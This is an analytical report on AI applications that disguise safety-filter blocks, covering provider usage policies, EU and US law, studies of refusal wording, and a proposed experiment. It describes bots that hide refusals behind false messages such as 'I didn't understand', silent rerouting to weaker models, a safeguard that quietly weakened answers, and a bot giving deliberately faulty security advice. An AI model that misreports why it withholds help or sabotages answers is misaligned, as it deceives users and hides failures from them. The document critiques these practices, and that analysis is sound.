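But the company could mistake legitimate users for attackers. A web design agency that checks its clients' sites for weaknesses might also open many accounts in a week and ask nearly identical questions about hacking. If the bot refused, the agency would call support and clear up the mistake, but if the bot gave it deliberately faulty security advice, the agency might apply that advice to all its clients' sites.

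## What provider policies and the law require developers to disclose

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic requires application developers to tell end users about a safety block. The EU's rules on AI and online content don't specifically address such blocks, and neither do the main consumer laws of the EU and the United States. But a developer who gives a false reason for a block may break a general ban on deception. Under consumer law, that depends largely on whether the user would have acted differently if she had known the truth.

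### Binding terms at OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers accept a provider's usage policy as part of their contract. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. A May 2025 version of its services agreement (OpenAI, 2025) made each customer responsible for all activity under its account, including that of people who use the customer's application. A newer agreement, in effect since January 2026, also covers the API, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms.

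The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas. An older version of Anthropic's commercial terms makes the policy part of the contract and requires customers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that their own users follow it.

Developers make these promises to the provider. The hosting company's customer hasn't signed the contract and usually can't enforce it. The provider can enforce it, but doesn't see what the application shows her.

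| Subject | OpenAI's usage policies | Anthropic's usage policy |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users that they are talking to AI | No general duty | A duty for all consumer-facing chatbots |
| Deceiving people | A general ban | Several bans, including one on deceptive techniques that impair decisions |
| Reporting problems | Appeals against enforcement, and a way to report misuse | An email address and feedback buttons for bad outputs |
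| Telling users about a safety block | No duty | No duty |

Anthropic's chatbot rule applies only to chatbots that communicate with "external users", so it doesn't cover an assistant that only a company's employees use. The developer must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, either at the start of each chat or somewhere in the interface, but needn't name Claude. OpenAI once had a similar rule. According to an unofficial copy of its policy from that time, *Usage policies* (2023), chatbots had to disclose that they were AI systems. Consumer products in medicine, finance and law also had to warn people of the AI's "potential limitations", which could have included its filters. OpenAI's current policy has neither requirement.

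Labeling the bot as AI does little to help the hosting customer. It may even make "I didn't understand" more believable, since people expect bots to misunderstand them.

Anthropic has stricter rules for advice on matters such as health, law and money. If a pharmacy's bot interprets someone's symptoms to decide how urgent they are, a qualified person has to review the recommendation before the bot gives it, and the pharmacy must tell the user that AI produced it. The daughter who asks whether her mother needs treatment after too much paracetamol is asking for this kind of recommendation. But these requirements apply only to advice the user receives, so if a filter blocks the answer, the pharmacy owes her no disclosure under this rule.

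### Whether a false error message breaks the bans on deception

OpenAI doesn't allow customers to use its services "to manipulate or deceive people". A developer whose bot says "Sorry, I didn't understand" when it blocks a request could argue that OpenAI had more serious conduct in mind, since its examples include fraud, impersonation, academic dishonesty and election interference. The developer could also argue that the message comes from its own code and not from an OpenAI model, but this second defence is not as good, and it is weak if the whole bot counts as a use of OpenAI's services.

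The same clause also bans uses that interfere with people's access to education or critical services. A benefits office whose bot keeps asking a claimant to reword a blocked question comes closer to breaking this rule than a shop whose bot does the same, especially if the bot is the only quick way to reach the office.

Anthropic bans products that use deceptive techniques "to distort behavior by impairing decision-making". The rule covers the whole product, so it applies whether Claude or a programmer wrote the message. The message does change the hosting customer's behaviour, since she rewords a clear question when she should be calling support. However, the words "to distort" suggest that the rule requires a purpose. A company has one if it displays "Please try again later" to keep people from phoning its staff, but not if it never thought about its default reply.

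Anthropic also says that a block by its real-time safeguards "does not by itself indicate a violation of the Usage Policy". A developer who displays "Your message violates our AI supplier's policy" after every refusal therefore claims more than Anthropic does.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels are not well suited to disguised blocks. OpenAI accepts appeals from people who think it made a mistake in enforcing its policy, but the hosting customer doesn't know that OpenAI or anyone else has enforced anything. Anthropic invites reports of inaccurate, biased or harmful outputs, but a blocked question may produce no output, and she has no reason to write to Anthropic if she isn't told that the bot uses Claude.

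Anthropic also offers adjusted safeguards to some professionals through its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program. A security consultant who thinks her software is faulty won't know to apply.

Neither policy prohibits developers from telling users about a block. Both companies ban attempts to get around their safeguards. That ban might cover a message that coached users on which words to remove, but it wouldn't cover one that only told them a filter had acted. Anthropic supplies an explanation for developers to display.

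### When documentation becomes binding

Providers' technical guides are mostly advice, but an instruction in one could be part of the developer's contract. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), for example, require customers to use the API "in accordance with the applicable documentation".

OpenAI's guide to structured outputs mentions displaying a refusal as something a developer might do, but does not currently require it. If OpenAI changed "might" to "must", it could create a duty to show refusals without rewriting its usage policies. Anthropic puts its own advice on refusals, including the advice to retry on another model, under the heading "Best practices".

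OpenAI sets stricter honesty rules for some products. A developer who creates synthetic voices with its Prompt-to-Voice feature must disclose that the speech is AI-generated. The developer of a telephone bot could comply with this rule and still have the bot present a safety block to callers as ordinary confusion or error.

OpenAI requires people who build GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that others can use, to keep everything they publish about their GPTs "complete, accurate, and not misleading". The rule applies to a GPT's description in a catalogue. It would be a useful standard for error messages, but OpenAI doesn't extend it to those messages or to applications built on the API.

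Judging by Mowshowitz's comparison of the two versions, OpenAI still doesn't require developers to follow the Model Spec's transparency principles. This exemption is "subject to our Usage Policies", so a developer can decline to explain a block but can't use the exemption to justify deceiving people.

In the Spec, OpenAI also promises easy access to "trustworthy safety-critical information", but this commitment again applies only to its own consumer products. If the pharmacy voluntarily adopted the same commitment, its bot would have to give the daughter an emergency number regardless of what the filter did.

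OpenAI says it publishes the Spec partly for fairness, because people can challenge how an AI system treats them only if they know the reasons for it. But the hosting customer won't learn from a published document about the model that a separate filter stopped her question.

### The EU AI Act

The transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU AI Act require a company that supplies an AI system for direct contact with people to design it so that they are told they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. The notice must come no later than the first contact. The article also covers machine-readable marks on synthetic content, notices about emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, and labels on deepfakes and some published text. It has no rule about answers that a system withholds.

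The law requires the "provider" of a chatbot to make sure that users know it is AI. A hosting company that puts a bot into service under its own name will usually be the bot's provider, even though Anthropic or OpenAI supplies the model inside it.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 50 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers of systems already on the market more time to mark synthetic content. The proposal didn't concern the chatbot notice.

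Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems whose purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Anthropic's ban on deceptive techniques has similar wording but doesn't require significant harm.

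In most cases, "I didn't understand" on a web host's support page falls well short of this threshold. The pharmacy's message could lead to serious harm, but a stock reply that someone forgot to change isn't purposefully deceptive. For Article 5 to apply, the pharmacy would probably have to know how the message affected people in danger and keep using it for that effect.

### The duty to give reasons under the Digital Services Act

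Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which store information at their users' request, to give reasons when they restrict a user's content because it is illegal or breaks their terms. The service must explain the facts and the rule behind the decision, how to contest it and, where relevant, its use of automated tools. The duty covers removals, reduced visibility, suspensions and closed accounts.

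In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court applied this rule to a hidden restriction. It found that the social network X had breached the rule by reducing the visibility of Danny Mekić's account without giving him adequate reasons. Like the hosting customer, he could keep using the service but couldn't tell what the company had done.

Article 17 probably doesn't cover a chatbot's refusal. A support bot exists mainly to write replies, and saving the conversation may not make it a hosting service. More importantly, the article protects information that the user provided. After a block, the hosting customer's question is still in the chat, and she has lost an answer that the model would have written.

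Suppose an AI application lets people publish pictures they make with it, and a filter removes one from a user's public page. The application has restricted content it was storing for the user, so the duty to give reasons is much more likely to apply. If the filter had blocked the picture from being generated, the user might have no right to an explanation.

Suspensions are harder to classify. If an AI service counts as a hosting service and closes a user's account for breaking its terms, Article 17 requires it to give the user reasons, but only if it knows the user's electronic contact details. An anonymous visitor to a shop's website therefore wouldn't benefit. If OpenAI suspended the shop's own account, the visitor would also be affected, but any reasons would go to the shop.

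### How consumer law tests a misleading message

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers businesses' dealings with consumers before, during and after a sale. A business misleads consumers when it gives them false information, or when its overall presentation deceives them even if each statement is correct. The false or deceptive information has to concern certain subjects, such as a product's main characteristics, customer assistance after a sale, or the consumer's rights. Leaving out information a consumer needs can also be misleading.

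The practice must also be likely to make the average consumer take a *transactional decision* she wouldn't otherwise have taken. These decisions include whether to buy, pay for or keep something, and whether to use a right under the contract. The EU's Court of Justice reads the term broadly. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), a case about a supermarket's advertisement for a discounted laptop, the court held that a decision to enter a shop counts.

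A developer can't avoid liability by proving good intentions. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), a travel agency advertised exclusive access to certain hotels because the hotels had promised it, but the hotels broke that promise. The court held that a misleading practice is unfair even if the business took proper care. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a cable company gave one customer the wrong billing dates while he was trying to cancel his contract. The court held that a mistake affecting a single consumer could be a misleading practice.

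These rulings matter because many disguised blocks come from default settings. A shop that never read its platform's stock reply is morally less to blame than one that chose a false message. Under the directive, its ignorance doesn't make a misleading message lawful, although it may affect the penalty.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive practices. According to the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably, and if the misleading part is *material*, meaning likely to affect the consumer's conduct or decision about a product or service. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent to deceive.

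Materiality may be easier to show than the changed transactional decision required by the EU test. When the hosting customer rewords her question three times, the false message has affected her conduct in using the bot. Under the EU test, she would have to link the message to a decision such as keeping her contract or asking for a refund.

American states have passed chatbot laws that deal with other kinds of disclosure. Maine's 2025 law requires businesses to tell consumers that they are dealing with a chatbot if they might otherwise think it was human. California's law on companion chatbots, in effect since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for preventing content about suicide, which includes referring users at risk to crisis services. Operators must therefore tell these users something useful when a filter blocks such content, but they do not have to mention the filter.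 The California law excludes bots used only for customer service, so it probably does not cover the pharmacy's bot.

The FTC showed an interest in hidden restrictions in February 2025, when it asked the public for examples of technology platforms denying or degrading people's access to services because of their speech or affiliations. The request created no new duty.

### A free shopping bot that says "I didn't understand"

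Suppose a woman asks the chatbot on a shop's website whether a kitchen knife can cut through bone. A filter misclassifies the question as violent and blocks it, and the chatbot replies that it didn't understand. She reads the product page and buys the knife.

The message was false, but she would have trouble proving that it changed her purchase. Under the law, the false message is compared with an honest one or, in an omission case, with the information the shop left out. It isn't compared with the answer she wanted, because the shop had no duty to provide one. If the bot had written "I can't help with that", she would probably have read the same product page and bought the same knife.

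A few days after delivery, she decides she doesn't want it. EU law gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases. On the thirteenth day she asks, "How do I send this knife back?" The filter blocks this question too, and the bot replies, "Something went wrong. Please try again later." She tries again two days later and finds she has missed the deadline.

Here the shop gave false information about its customer service, and she put off using her right to withdraw because of it. If an honest refusal would have led her to look up the returns address that evening, the message changed a transactional decision. The shop could argue that a reasonably careful consumer would have checked the order confirmation, where the shop has to explain that right. The claim isn't certain to succeed, but it is much stronger than the one about the purchase.

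"I didn't understand" would have been somewhat less harmful on the thirteenth day, because it doesn't tell her to wait. Whether a stock reply is legally risky therefore depends on the question it follows, and the shop can't predict which questions a filter will stop.

The directive applies even though the bot is free, because it covers practices connected with selling goods, and a bot that handles returns is part of how the shop deals with its buyers. The shop is also responsible for what the bot tells them, even if Google or Microsoft wrote the default message.

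An American shopper might meet the materiality test more easily but get less from it. She can't sue under Section 5, because only the FTC enforces it, and the agency has little reason to pursue one shop over a few wasted minutes. State consumer laws often let individuals sue, but many require a financial loss. California's Unfair Competition Law, for example, requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property, which would cover the price of an unwanted knife but not an evening spent rewording questions.

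### A paid professional tool that silently uses a weaker model

Suppose a security engineer pays 60 dollars a month for a code editor and selects Claude Fable 5 from its menu. Whenever a filter flags one of her requests, the editor sends it to Opus 4.8 instead. The menu still shows Fable 5, and the editor shows no notice of the switch.

The link to a decision is much clearer in this case because the menu identifies the model, the model is a main reason the engineer pays, and she decides every month whether to renew. If she knew that many of her requests went to Opus, she might choose a cheaper plan or apply to Anthropic for adjusted safeguards.

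If the engineer bought the editor for her work, however, the EU directive doesn't protect her, because it covers only people acting outside their trade or profession. She would have to rely on her contract or on national rules about misleading advertising between businesses. A student who bought the same editor to write games as a hobby could use the directive. The FTC has used Section 5 to protect small businesses as well as private individuals, so the engineer may have better protection in the United States.

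How much the switch matters depends on the user's work. Someone building recipe websites might have one request in a thousand rerouted, while a security engineer might have 300 in a thousand. Under the directive, a business practice aimed at a particular group is judged by its effect on the average member of that group. A company that advertises its editor to security engineers therefore couldn't defend itself by pointing out that most programmers never see a switch.

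Regulators have already acted against companies that reduced a product's performance without telling people clearly enough. Apple slowed some older iPhones through software updates so that ageing batteries wouldn't cause sudden shutdowns. The purpose was legitimate, but owners didn't know why their phones had slowed down, and some may have replaced them unnecessarily. In February 2020, France's consumer-protection agency announced that Apple had agreed to pay 25 million euros for failing to inform owners.

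In the United States, AT&T sold mobile plans with "unlimited" data, then sharply reduced the speed for customers who went over a certain amount. The FTC alleged that the company hadn't disclosed this adequately, and in 2019 AT&T agreed to pay $60 million. Both cases ended in settlements, and neither involved AI. But both companies faced action over what they had told customers, even though protecting a battery or a busy network is a legitimate reason to reduce speed. Having a legitimate reason for a safety filter probably wouldn't protect a developer from similar action over what it tells users.

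The editor's maker might have a defence if it never promised a particular model. If the menu had only "Automatic", with a note that the editor chooses a model for each request, a switch to Opus would be part of the service she bought. It would also be harder to argue that the switch affected her decision if the maker could show that Opus did her tasks just as well.

Disclosure outside the interface is a weaker defence, because the FTC doesn't generally accept fine print as a cure for a misleading claim in plain view. Cursor's documentation, for example, explains that flagged requests go to Opus, and a user who reads it can't reasonably complain of secrecy. But if an editor displays "Fable 5" above an answer from Opus, the misleading claim is on the screen in front of the user.

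The developer would also have trouble arguing that it couldn't have known a fallback model had answered. Anthropic's sample code detects this in a few lines. For Claude Haiku 5.5, developers can't turn on Anthropic's automatic server-side switching. According to Anthropic, they have to set up the retry in their own software, so a switch away from that model is unlikely to happen without their knowledge.

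The position would be different if the provider weakened the answer itself and sent no signal, as Anthropic's original safeguard in Fable 5 did. The editor's menu would then be accurate, and the editor's maker would have nothing to detect. A complaint about deception would have to be against Anthropic, which had disclosed the safeguard in a long technical document that few subscribers to a code editor would open.

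## How the wording of a refusal changes trust and behaviour

Under consumer law, much depends on whether a false message changed what someone did. Experiments on AI refusals could help to settle that, but nearly all of them compare recognisable refusals that differ in tone, in the reason given or in how much help comes with them. A disguised block raises a separate question because it gives the user a false cause for the failure. No published experiment seems to have compared what people do after seeing "I didn't understand" with what they do after seeing an honest notice for the same block. The evidence on false causes therefore comes mostly from studies of other subjects.

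### Adding a reason to a refusal

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, on subjects such as health, law and finance, with replies from an AI system. The replies included equal numbers of correct and deliberately wrong answers. In four of the five groups, either 2 or 4 of the 18 replies were refusals. Two of these groups read only "I'm unable to answer that question." The other two were also told that the system hadn't found enough relevant information or had found conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5.

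In the groups with 2 refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. In the groups with 4 refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be chance. A reason may make an occasional refusal more acceptable without making up for repeated ones. The hosting company's customer, who rewords a clear question three times, also faces repeated refusals, but the comparison is loose because each refusal in the experiment concerned a different question and participants could not reword anything.

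Refusals scored badly even when they gave a reason. Participants were more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, although they rated wrong answers as less accurate than correct ones. Refusals scored about 1.9 points below answers in general, while wrong answers scored only about 0.75 points below correct ones. A provider that replaces a refusal with a weakened answer, as Anthropic at first did with Claude Fable 5, will probably get better ratings even if the answer is poor.

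At the end, participants rated the whole system on qualities such as competence and trustworthiness, and the five groups' ratings didn't differ significantly. Only people with a strong need for definite answers rated the refusing systems lower, by about 0.4 points out of 5. So a company may gain little by disguising blocks to protect its bot's reputation, at least when refusals are no more common than in this experiment.

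Nahar and colleagues gave participants invented reasons for refusals to answer questions that the same two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had answered for other participants. The experiment therefore shows, by accident, that a made-up reason can please people who can't check it. No group received a true reason for comparison, and participants were debriefed only after their last ratings, so the experiment can't show how they would have felt about the invention. The refusals also concerned missing knowledge, not safety.

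### Five responses to the same question

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested refusals made on safety grounds. They asked 480 people in the United States to put two questions to each of four chatbots, and assigned them a motive to imagine for each question. For example, some participants asked about common ways to prevent network intrusions as an IT specialist protecting a company, and others as someone planning to break into one. The researchers had written all the replies in advance with GPT-4o.

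Each reply used one of five strategies: a full answer, a refusal without a reason, a refusal with a reason, a refusal with an offer of something on a safer topic, or what the researchers call *partial compliance*. A partially compliant reply gives general information but no usable detail, and never mentions that anything is missing.

The experiment also varied whether the reply suited the motive. For half of the participants, innocent motives got full answers and harmful ones got some form of refusal, while for the other half it was the reverse. Participants rated each reply on seven-point scales, giving 3,840 sets of ratings. Compared with a full answer, the ratings changed as follows:

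| Response | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration | Willingness to use the chatbot again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compliance | −1.41 | −0.94 | +1.11 | −1.21 |
| Refusal with a reason | −2.68 | −1.10 | +2.31 | −2.19 |
| Refusal with a safer alternative | −2.74 | −1.77 | +2.27 | −2.25 |
| Refusal without a reason | −3.45 | −2.63 | +2.85 | −2.98 |

People who got a reason for a refusal rated the chatbot about 1.5 points more transparent than people who got a bare refusal. But they still hadn't got what they asked for, and they were only about 0.8 points more satisfied.

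Partial compliance is the closest thing in these experiments to a disguised block. The researchers told GPT-4o to make these replies vague and to leave out any statement of refusal. Participants still rated them about as transparent as refusals that gave a reason. People can't rate a reply lower for hiding something they haven't noticed, so the score measures how open the chatbot seemed. The researchers didn't collect ratings from people who knew the vagueness was deliberate.

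Whether a reply matched people's expectations explained much of the variation in satisfaction, while the motive explained almost none. The link between expectations and satisfaction may be partly an artefact, because participants rated both at the same time and annoyed participants may have given low ratings on both.

The results also suggest that innocent people mind refusals more than people with harmful motives do. The terms in one of the study's regressions add up to a drop in satisfaction of about 3.9 points for innocent people who got a bare refusal instead of a full answer, and about 3.0 points for people with harmful motives. For partial compliance, the drops were about 1.6 and 1.3 points. Zheng and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same regression, but they leave out its separate penalty for replies that don't suit the motive. In this design, that penalty applies to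 every innocent person who met a refusal.

Participants were playing a role in which their mother had taken too much paracetamol, a made-up emergency, and the researchers couldn't confirm that they kept to it. Each exchange also ended after one reply, so the experiment can't show whether people would have reworded the question or gone elsewhere.

Both experiments build on an earlier result. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four styles of denial in two studies, one on technical limits and the other on policy restrictions. The styles were a brief denial without a reason, a factual one, one that expressed an opinion about the request, and one that diverted the user to something else. Participants found the brief denials more frustrating, less useful, less appropriate and less relevant. They generally liked the diverting style.

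Zheng and colleagues found less benefit in offering a safer alternative. Refusals that did so scored about the same for satisfaction as refusals that gave a reason, and lower for transparency. The value of an alternative presumably depends on whether it helps. "Our support team can check for you" would solve the hosting customer's problem, while general reading on internet safety would not.

### How models word their own refusals

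These experiments used refusals that researchers had designed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, examined the refusals that models write by themselves. They sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and sorted the replies with a taxonomy that has three layers:

| Layer | What it records | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Whether the model did what the user asked | Fully, partly or not at all |
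| Rationale | The reason given for not doing it | None, lack of ability, the provider's rules, or ethics |
| Realisation | How the refusal is phrased | Openly or by implication, with features such as an apology, criticism, sympathy or an alternative |

Suppose someone asks how to read a colleague's email, and a model replies, "I can't help with that, because it would invade her privacy. If you're worried about a shared account, your IT department can check it." The model refuses openly, gives an ethical reason, and offers an alternative.

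Models refused 77 percent of the time. Of these refusals, 70 percent gave an ethical reason, 23 percent gave no reason, 6 percent cited rules and 1 percent cited a lack of ability. About 90 percent of the refusals were open. Two of the researchers sorted a trial set of 100 replies and agreed on the reason in every case. After finding that GPT-5.5 matched the agreed human labels for the reason about 94 percent of the time, they used it to sort the full collection.

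"I didn't understand" would probably count as a lack of ability, the rarest reason for a refusal. Models almost never give that reason when they refuse harmful requests, so a claim of confusion after a block is more likely to be text hard-coded in the application than text the model generated.

The analysis leaves out the blocks that applications can most easily disguise. In 2 percent of cases, a safety filter stopped the request and the researchers received an API error. They call this "in some ways a maximally bare refusal" but excluded these cases because the model had written nothing to classify.

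The taxonomy also classifies replies by the reason they give, whether or not that reason is true. A bot that failed to understand a request and a bot that hid a safety block behind the same sentence would get the same label. To study disguised blocks, researchers would have to compare the stated reason with the actual cause, which they could take from the provider's record.

Li and colleagues were mainly concerned about the moral tone. Many refusals criticised the request, and few showed warmth. Apologies appeared in more than 90 percent of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024, but in no more than 4 percent by early 2026. Even among refusals about suicide and self-harm, about 40 percent expressed disapproval. In *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, a study of the language of chatbot refusals, Zappavigna (2025) similarly found that they begin apologetically and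 then treat the matter as more serious.

Disapproval is easier to defend here than after a false positive, because the requests were harmful. But Li and colleagues didn't ask users how they felt about it.

### People who turn to chatbots for support

For *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), Tang, Qian and colleagues surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental-health support and 21 professionals, such as therapists and psychiatrists. They then interviewed 6 of the users and 10 of the professionals. Only 13 of the 32 users had met a refusal while using a chatbot this way, so the study is better evidence of which reactions are possible than of how common they are.

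One woman said she felt ashamed when a chatbot first told her it couldn't talk about something. Yet she came to prefer such blunt refusals to soft ones, in which the chatbot steers the conversation to another topic. She called the soft ones "camouflaged" and said they spoiled the voice she relied on. With a blunt refusal, she at least knew that something she'd said had triggered the system.

The same woman liked a message from Replika, a companion chatbot: "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic." It tells the user that the topic is the problem, so she wouldn't waste time rephrasing her message, as someone who reads "I didn't understand" would. Her approval is therefore not simply an argument for claiming inability. The Replika message may also be untrue, since a company can leave a topic blocked for good.

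When a man in the study mentioned that alcohol made him more tired as he got older, the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice. He felt that it was no longer on his side and wondered what would happen to the information he'd given it. An honest notice about a safety filter could cause the same worry. The man suggested that a chatbot should first check whether it had understood him. A safety block disguised as confusion imitates this kind of question. He would answer it in good faith, but his explanation might not change the filter's decision.

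The professionals worried about people already in distress. One thought that someone who felt hopeless would take a refusal to mean that even the AI didn't want to help. Tang and colleagues also found that users often cared less about the literal meaning of a refusal than about whether it implied they had done something wrong. This helps explain why a false reason could be kinder to read than a true one, though it is no more useful to someone who needs to find help.

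### When the stated reason is a lack of ability

The experiments by Nahar, Zheng and their colleagues didn't compare "I can't" with "I won't" as reasons for refusing the same request, although researchers are familiar with the distinction. *Cannot or Should Not?*, a workshop paper on how models refuse, criticises earlier classifications for concentrating on what models should not do. Wester and colleagues studied both kinds of restriction, but in separate studies that each compared styles of denial.

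The closest large body of evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people ask two models the same question and choose the better reply. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. Ordinary answers won 36 percent of the time, refusals on technical grounds won 16 percent, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8 percent. The rest were losses or ties. When the other model gave an ordinary answer, technical refusals won 13 percent of the time and ethical refusals won 4 percent.

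People preferred refusals that cited inability twice as often as ethical refusals, but the difference may reflect what they asked as much as how the models replied. The two kinds of refusal were responses to different questions. Someone who asks for today's gold price can easily accept that a model has no live data, while someone who asks how to hack a computer is refused because of a rule. The labels also depended partly on the question. One of Pasch's examples of an ethical refusal is "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request", which gives no reason.

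Most technical refusals of this kind are presumably also true. Someone who reads that a model has no live data learns to check a financial website instead. Telling the hosting customer that her question was unclear leads her to clarify it, which is useless.

In *Beyond Compliance*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked 22 creative writers to bring requests from their own work, such as an outline for a story, and let them see GPT-4o carry these out. They then instructed the model to refuse the same requests. Each time, the model said that it was inappropriate to ask an AI and that an AI lacked the human abilities the task required.

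Writers who thought of AI as a tool tended to prefer the claim of inability, which they found "objective" or "humbler". Some found the moral objection "scolding". These writers had just watched the model do the work, so a doubtful claim of inability can sound better than a moral objection even to people with reason to doubt it. Others, who wanted something more like a friend, found the moral objection caring.

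The writers knew that the researchers had arranged the refusals, and none of them urgently needed the answer. But when the AI said it was unable to help, one writer, who was working on a story about a real religion, took this to mean that the AI might lead them to write something their readers would dislike. Similarly, a customer who is told "I didn't understand" could conclude that the bot is bad at reading English.

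### Who gets the blame

A false message may also change whom people hold responsible. Li and colleagues draw on research into human conversation, in which saying you can't do something puts the responsibility on you, citing a rule puts it on an outside authority, and objecting on moral grounds puts it on the person who asked. If users read chatbots the same way, they would be annoyed at whoever runs the filter when told "A safety filter stopped this answer", but at the hosting company's engineers when told "Something went wrong".

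When a bot replies "I didn't understand. Could you rephrase that?", it is less clear who is at fault, because the bot admits a weakness but also asks the customer to do better. A confident person may blame the bot, while someone writing in a second language may blame herself.

These are predictions from theory. Nahar, Zheng, Pasch and their colleagues didn't ask participants whose fault the refusal was, and Li and colleagues had no participants. The interviews by Tang and colleagues show that some people feel at fault after an open refusal, but not whether a false claim of confusion makes this better or worse.

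### When people discover a deception

Most people who encounter a disguised block will never find out that it was one. The few who do may tell others, as users of Cursor and Codex did when they noticed that another model had answered. The evidence on how such discoveries affect trust again comes from other settings.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports an experiment with an AI agent that gave advice while following a hidden incentive. Participants whose interface exposed the agent's manipulative tactics rated their trust in its good intentions at 3.51 on average, against 5.02 for participants whose interface didn't. The difference is 0.84 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered large.

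After the session, everyone learned of the agent's real incentive. People who had seen the tactics exposed still rated its advice lower than the others did. Trust in AI in general had also fallen in both groups since the start, even among people who learned the truth only at the end. The experiment offers some support for the idea that one deceptive product can damage trust in others. However, an agent that manipulates people for gain is worse than a bot that hides a refusal, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect of a hidden refusal would be.

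*Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025) examined displays that vehicles use to communicate with people, including signals that might mislead people for their own good. Participants who had heard that deception was possible trusted the display less, whether or not it deceived them.

If this holds for chatbots, customers will doubt "I didn't understand" even when the bot really is confused, once a hosting company admits to using the message for blocks. Users of Fable 5 faced a similar problem when they learned about its hidden safeguard, because even people who never triggered it could wonder whether it had caused a strange answer.

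The same result complicates the case for more disclosure, because the warning lowered trust even among participants whom the display never misled. An honest company that starts explaining its filters may look worse, for a while, than a competitor that stays silent. Lower trust isn't always bad, though, because it is a mistake to completely trust a bot that sometimes withholds answers.

### Whether a false message could please people more

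A false "I didn't understand" probably pleases people more than a bare refusal, at least the first time. It doesn't criticise them, it suggests that the bot is still trying, and it gives them something to try next. Some writers' preference for a claim of inability is some evidence for this, and the figures from Chatbot Arena are weaker evidence.

The advantage has probably gone by the third attempt. The customer has spent several minutes on a problem her wording didn't cause, and seeing the same reason again no longer helps. The result for frequent refusals in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues fits this guess but doesn't test it. A company that asks customers to rate only the bot's first reply would miss the change.

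The experiments are only moderately encouraging for people who want users to know about safety blocks. On average, giving a reason makes an open refusal less unpleasant, but Zheng and colleagues found that an explained refusal was still much closer to a bare refusal than to a full answer. Moral reasons can irritate people, and the explained refusals in that experiment were written in the model's own voice. A notice such as "An automatic filter stopped this answer. It sometimes stops harmless questions" blames neither the user nor the bot. It might work better than a moral reason, but neither Nahar and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues tested such a notice.

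Such a notice could send the customer to the support desk sooner, a practical benefit that satisfaction ratings also don't measure. None of these experiments tracked whether participants found help elsewhere.

There is evidence that the same wording can seem scolding to one person and kind to another. This supports letting developers choose the tone of a refusal, but not letting them invent the reason for it, because the experiments that varied tone found wording people preferred without making up a cause for the block.

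Partial compliance beat every open refusal on every measure in Zheng and colleagues' results table, a finding that defenders of hidden blocks can cite. The experiment shows that vague answers annoy people less, but it did not test whether they keep a filter's boundary secret. The participants with harmful motives asked only one question and read one reply, whereas someone probing a filter would have sent more questions and compared the replies.

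### An experiment on false causes

A direct test would give participants a practice web-hosting account and 15 minutes to find out whether a stranger has logged in and lock the stranger out. A support bot would answer most questions normally but block any question about other people's logins, whatever the wording. Participants could still finish the task by opening the right page of the account settings or by contacting a human support desk. The researchers would randomly assign each person to one of four messages:

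| Message after each block | Cause it gives |
|---|---|
| "Sorry, I didn't understand. Could you rephrase that?" | A false one |
| "Something went wrong. Please try again later." | A misleading one |
| "I can't help with that." | None |
| "An automatic safety filter stopped this answer. It sometimes stops harmless questions." | The true one |

Half of each group would also read "Our support team can check for you." Without this variation, the researchers might credit honesty with a benefit that came from the referral.

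The researchers would mainly measure whether participants secured the account and how long they took. They would also count how often people reworded the question, and ask them to rate their satisfaction after the first block and again at the end. The two ratings would show whether satisfaction with a false message starts high and then falls. Participants would then explain in their own words why they thought the bot hadn't answered, and divide 100 points of blame among themselves, the bot, the hosting company and the company that supplies its AI. They could also use a button to report what they thought had gone wrong.

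The next day, half of each group would read that a safety filter had stopped their question. The other half would read a note of the same length about the support desk's opening hours. People who had already seen the honest notice would learn nothing new from reading about the filter, so any drop in their trust would come from the repeated mention alone. If trust fell further in the other groups, the difference would be the effect of discovering the filter.

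Everyone would then start another task with the same bot, which would ask for clarification it really needed. If people who had discovered the false message ignored this request, the deception would have made an honest message less effective too. For the last task, participants could choose between the bot and the support desk.

With 360 people for each message, or 1,440 in all, the experiment would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 60 to 70 percent in the share who secured the account. Within each message group, it could detect a change in trust of about 0.3 standard deviations after the discovery, which is much smaller than the effect in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. The researchers would need to recruit extra people because not everyone would return on the second day.

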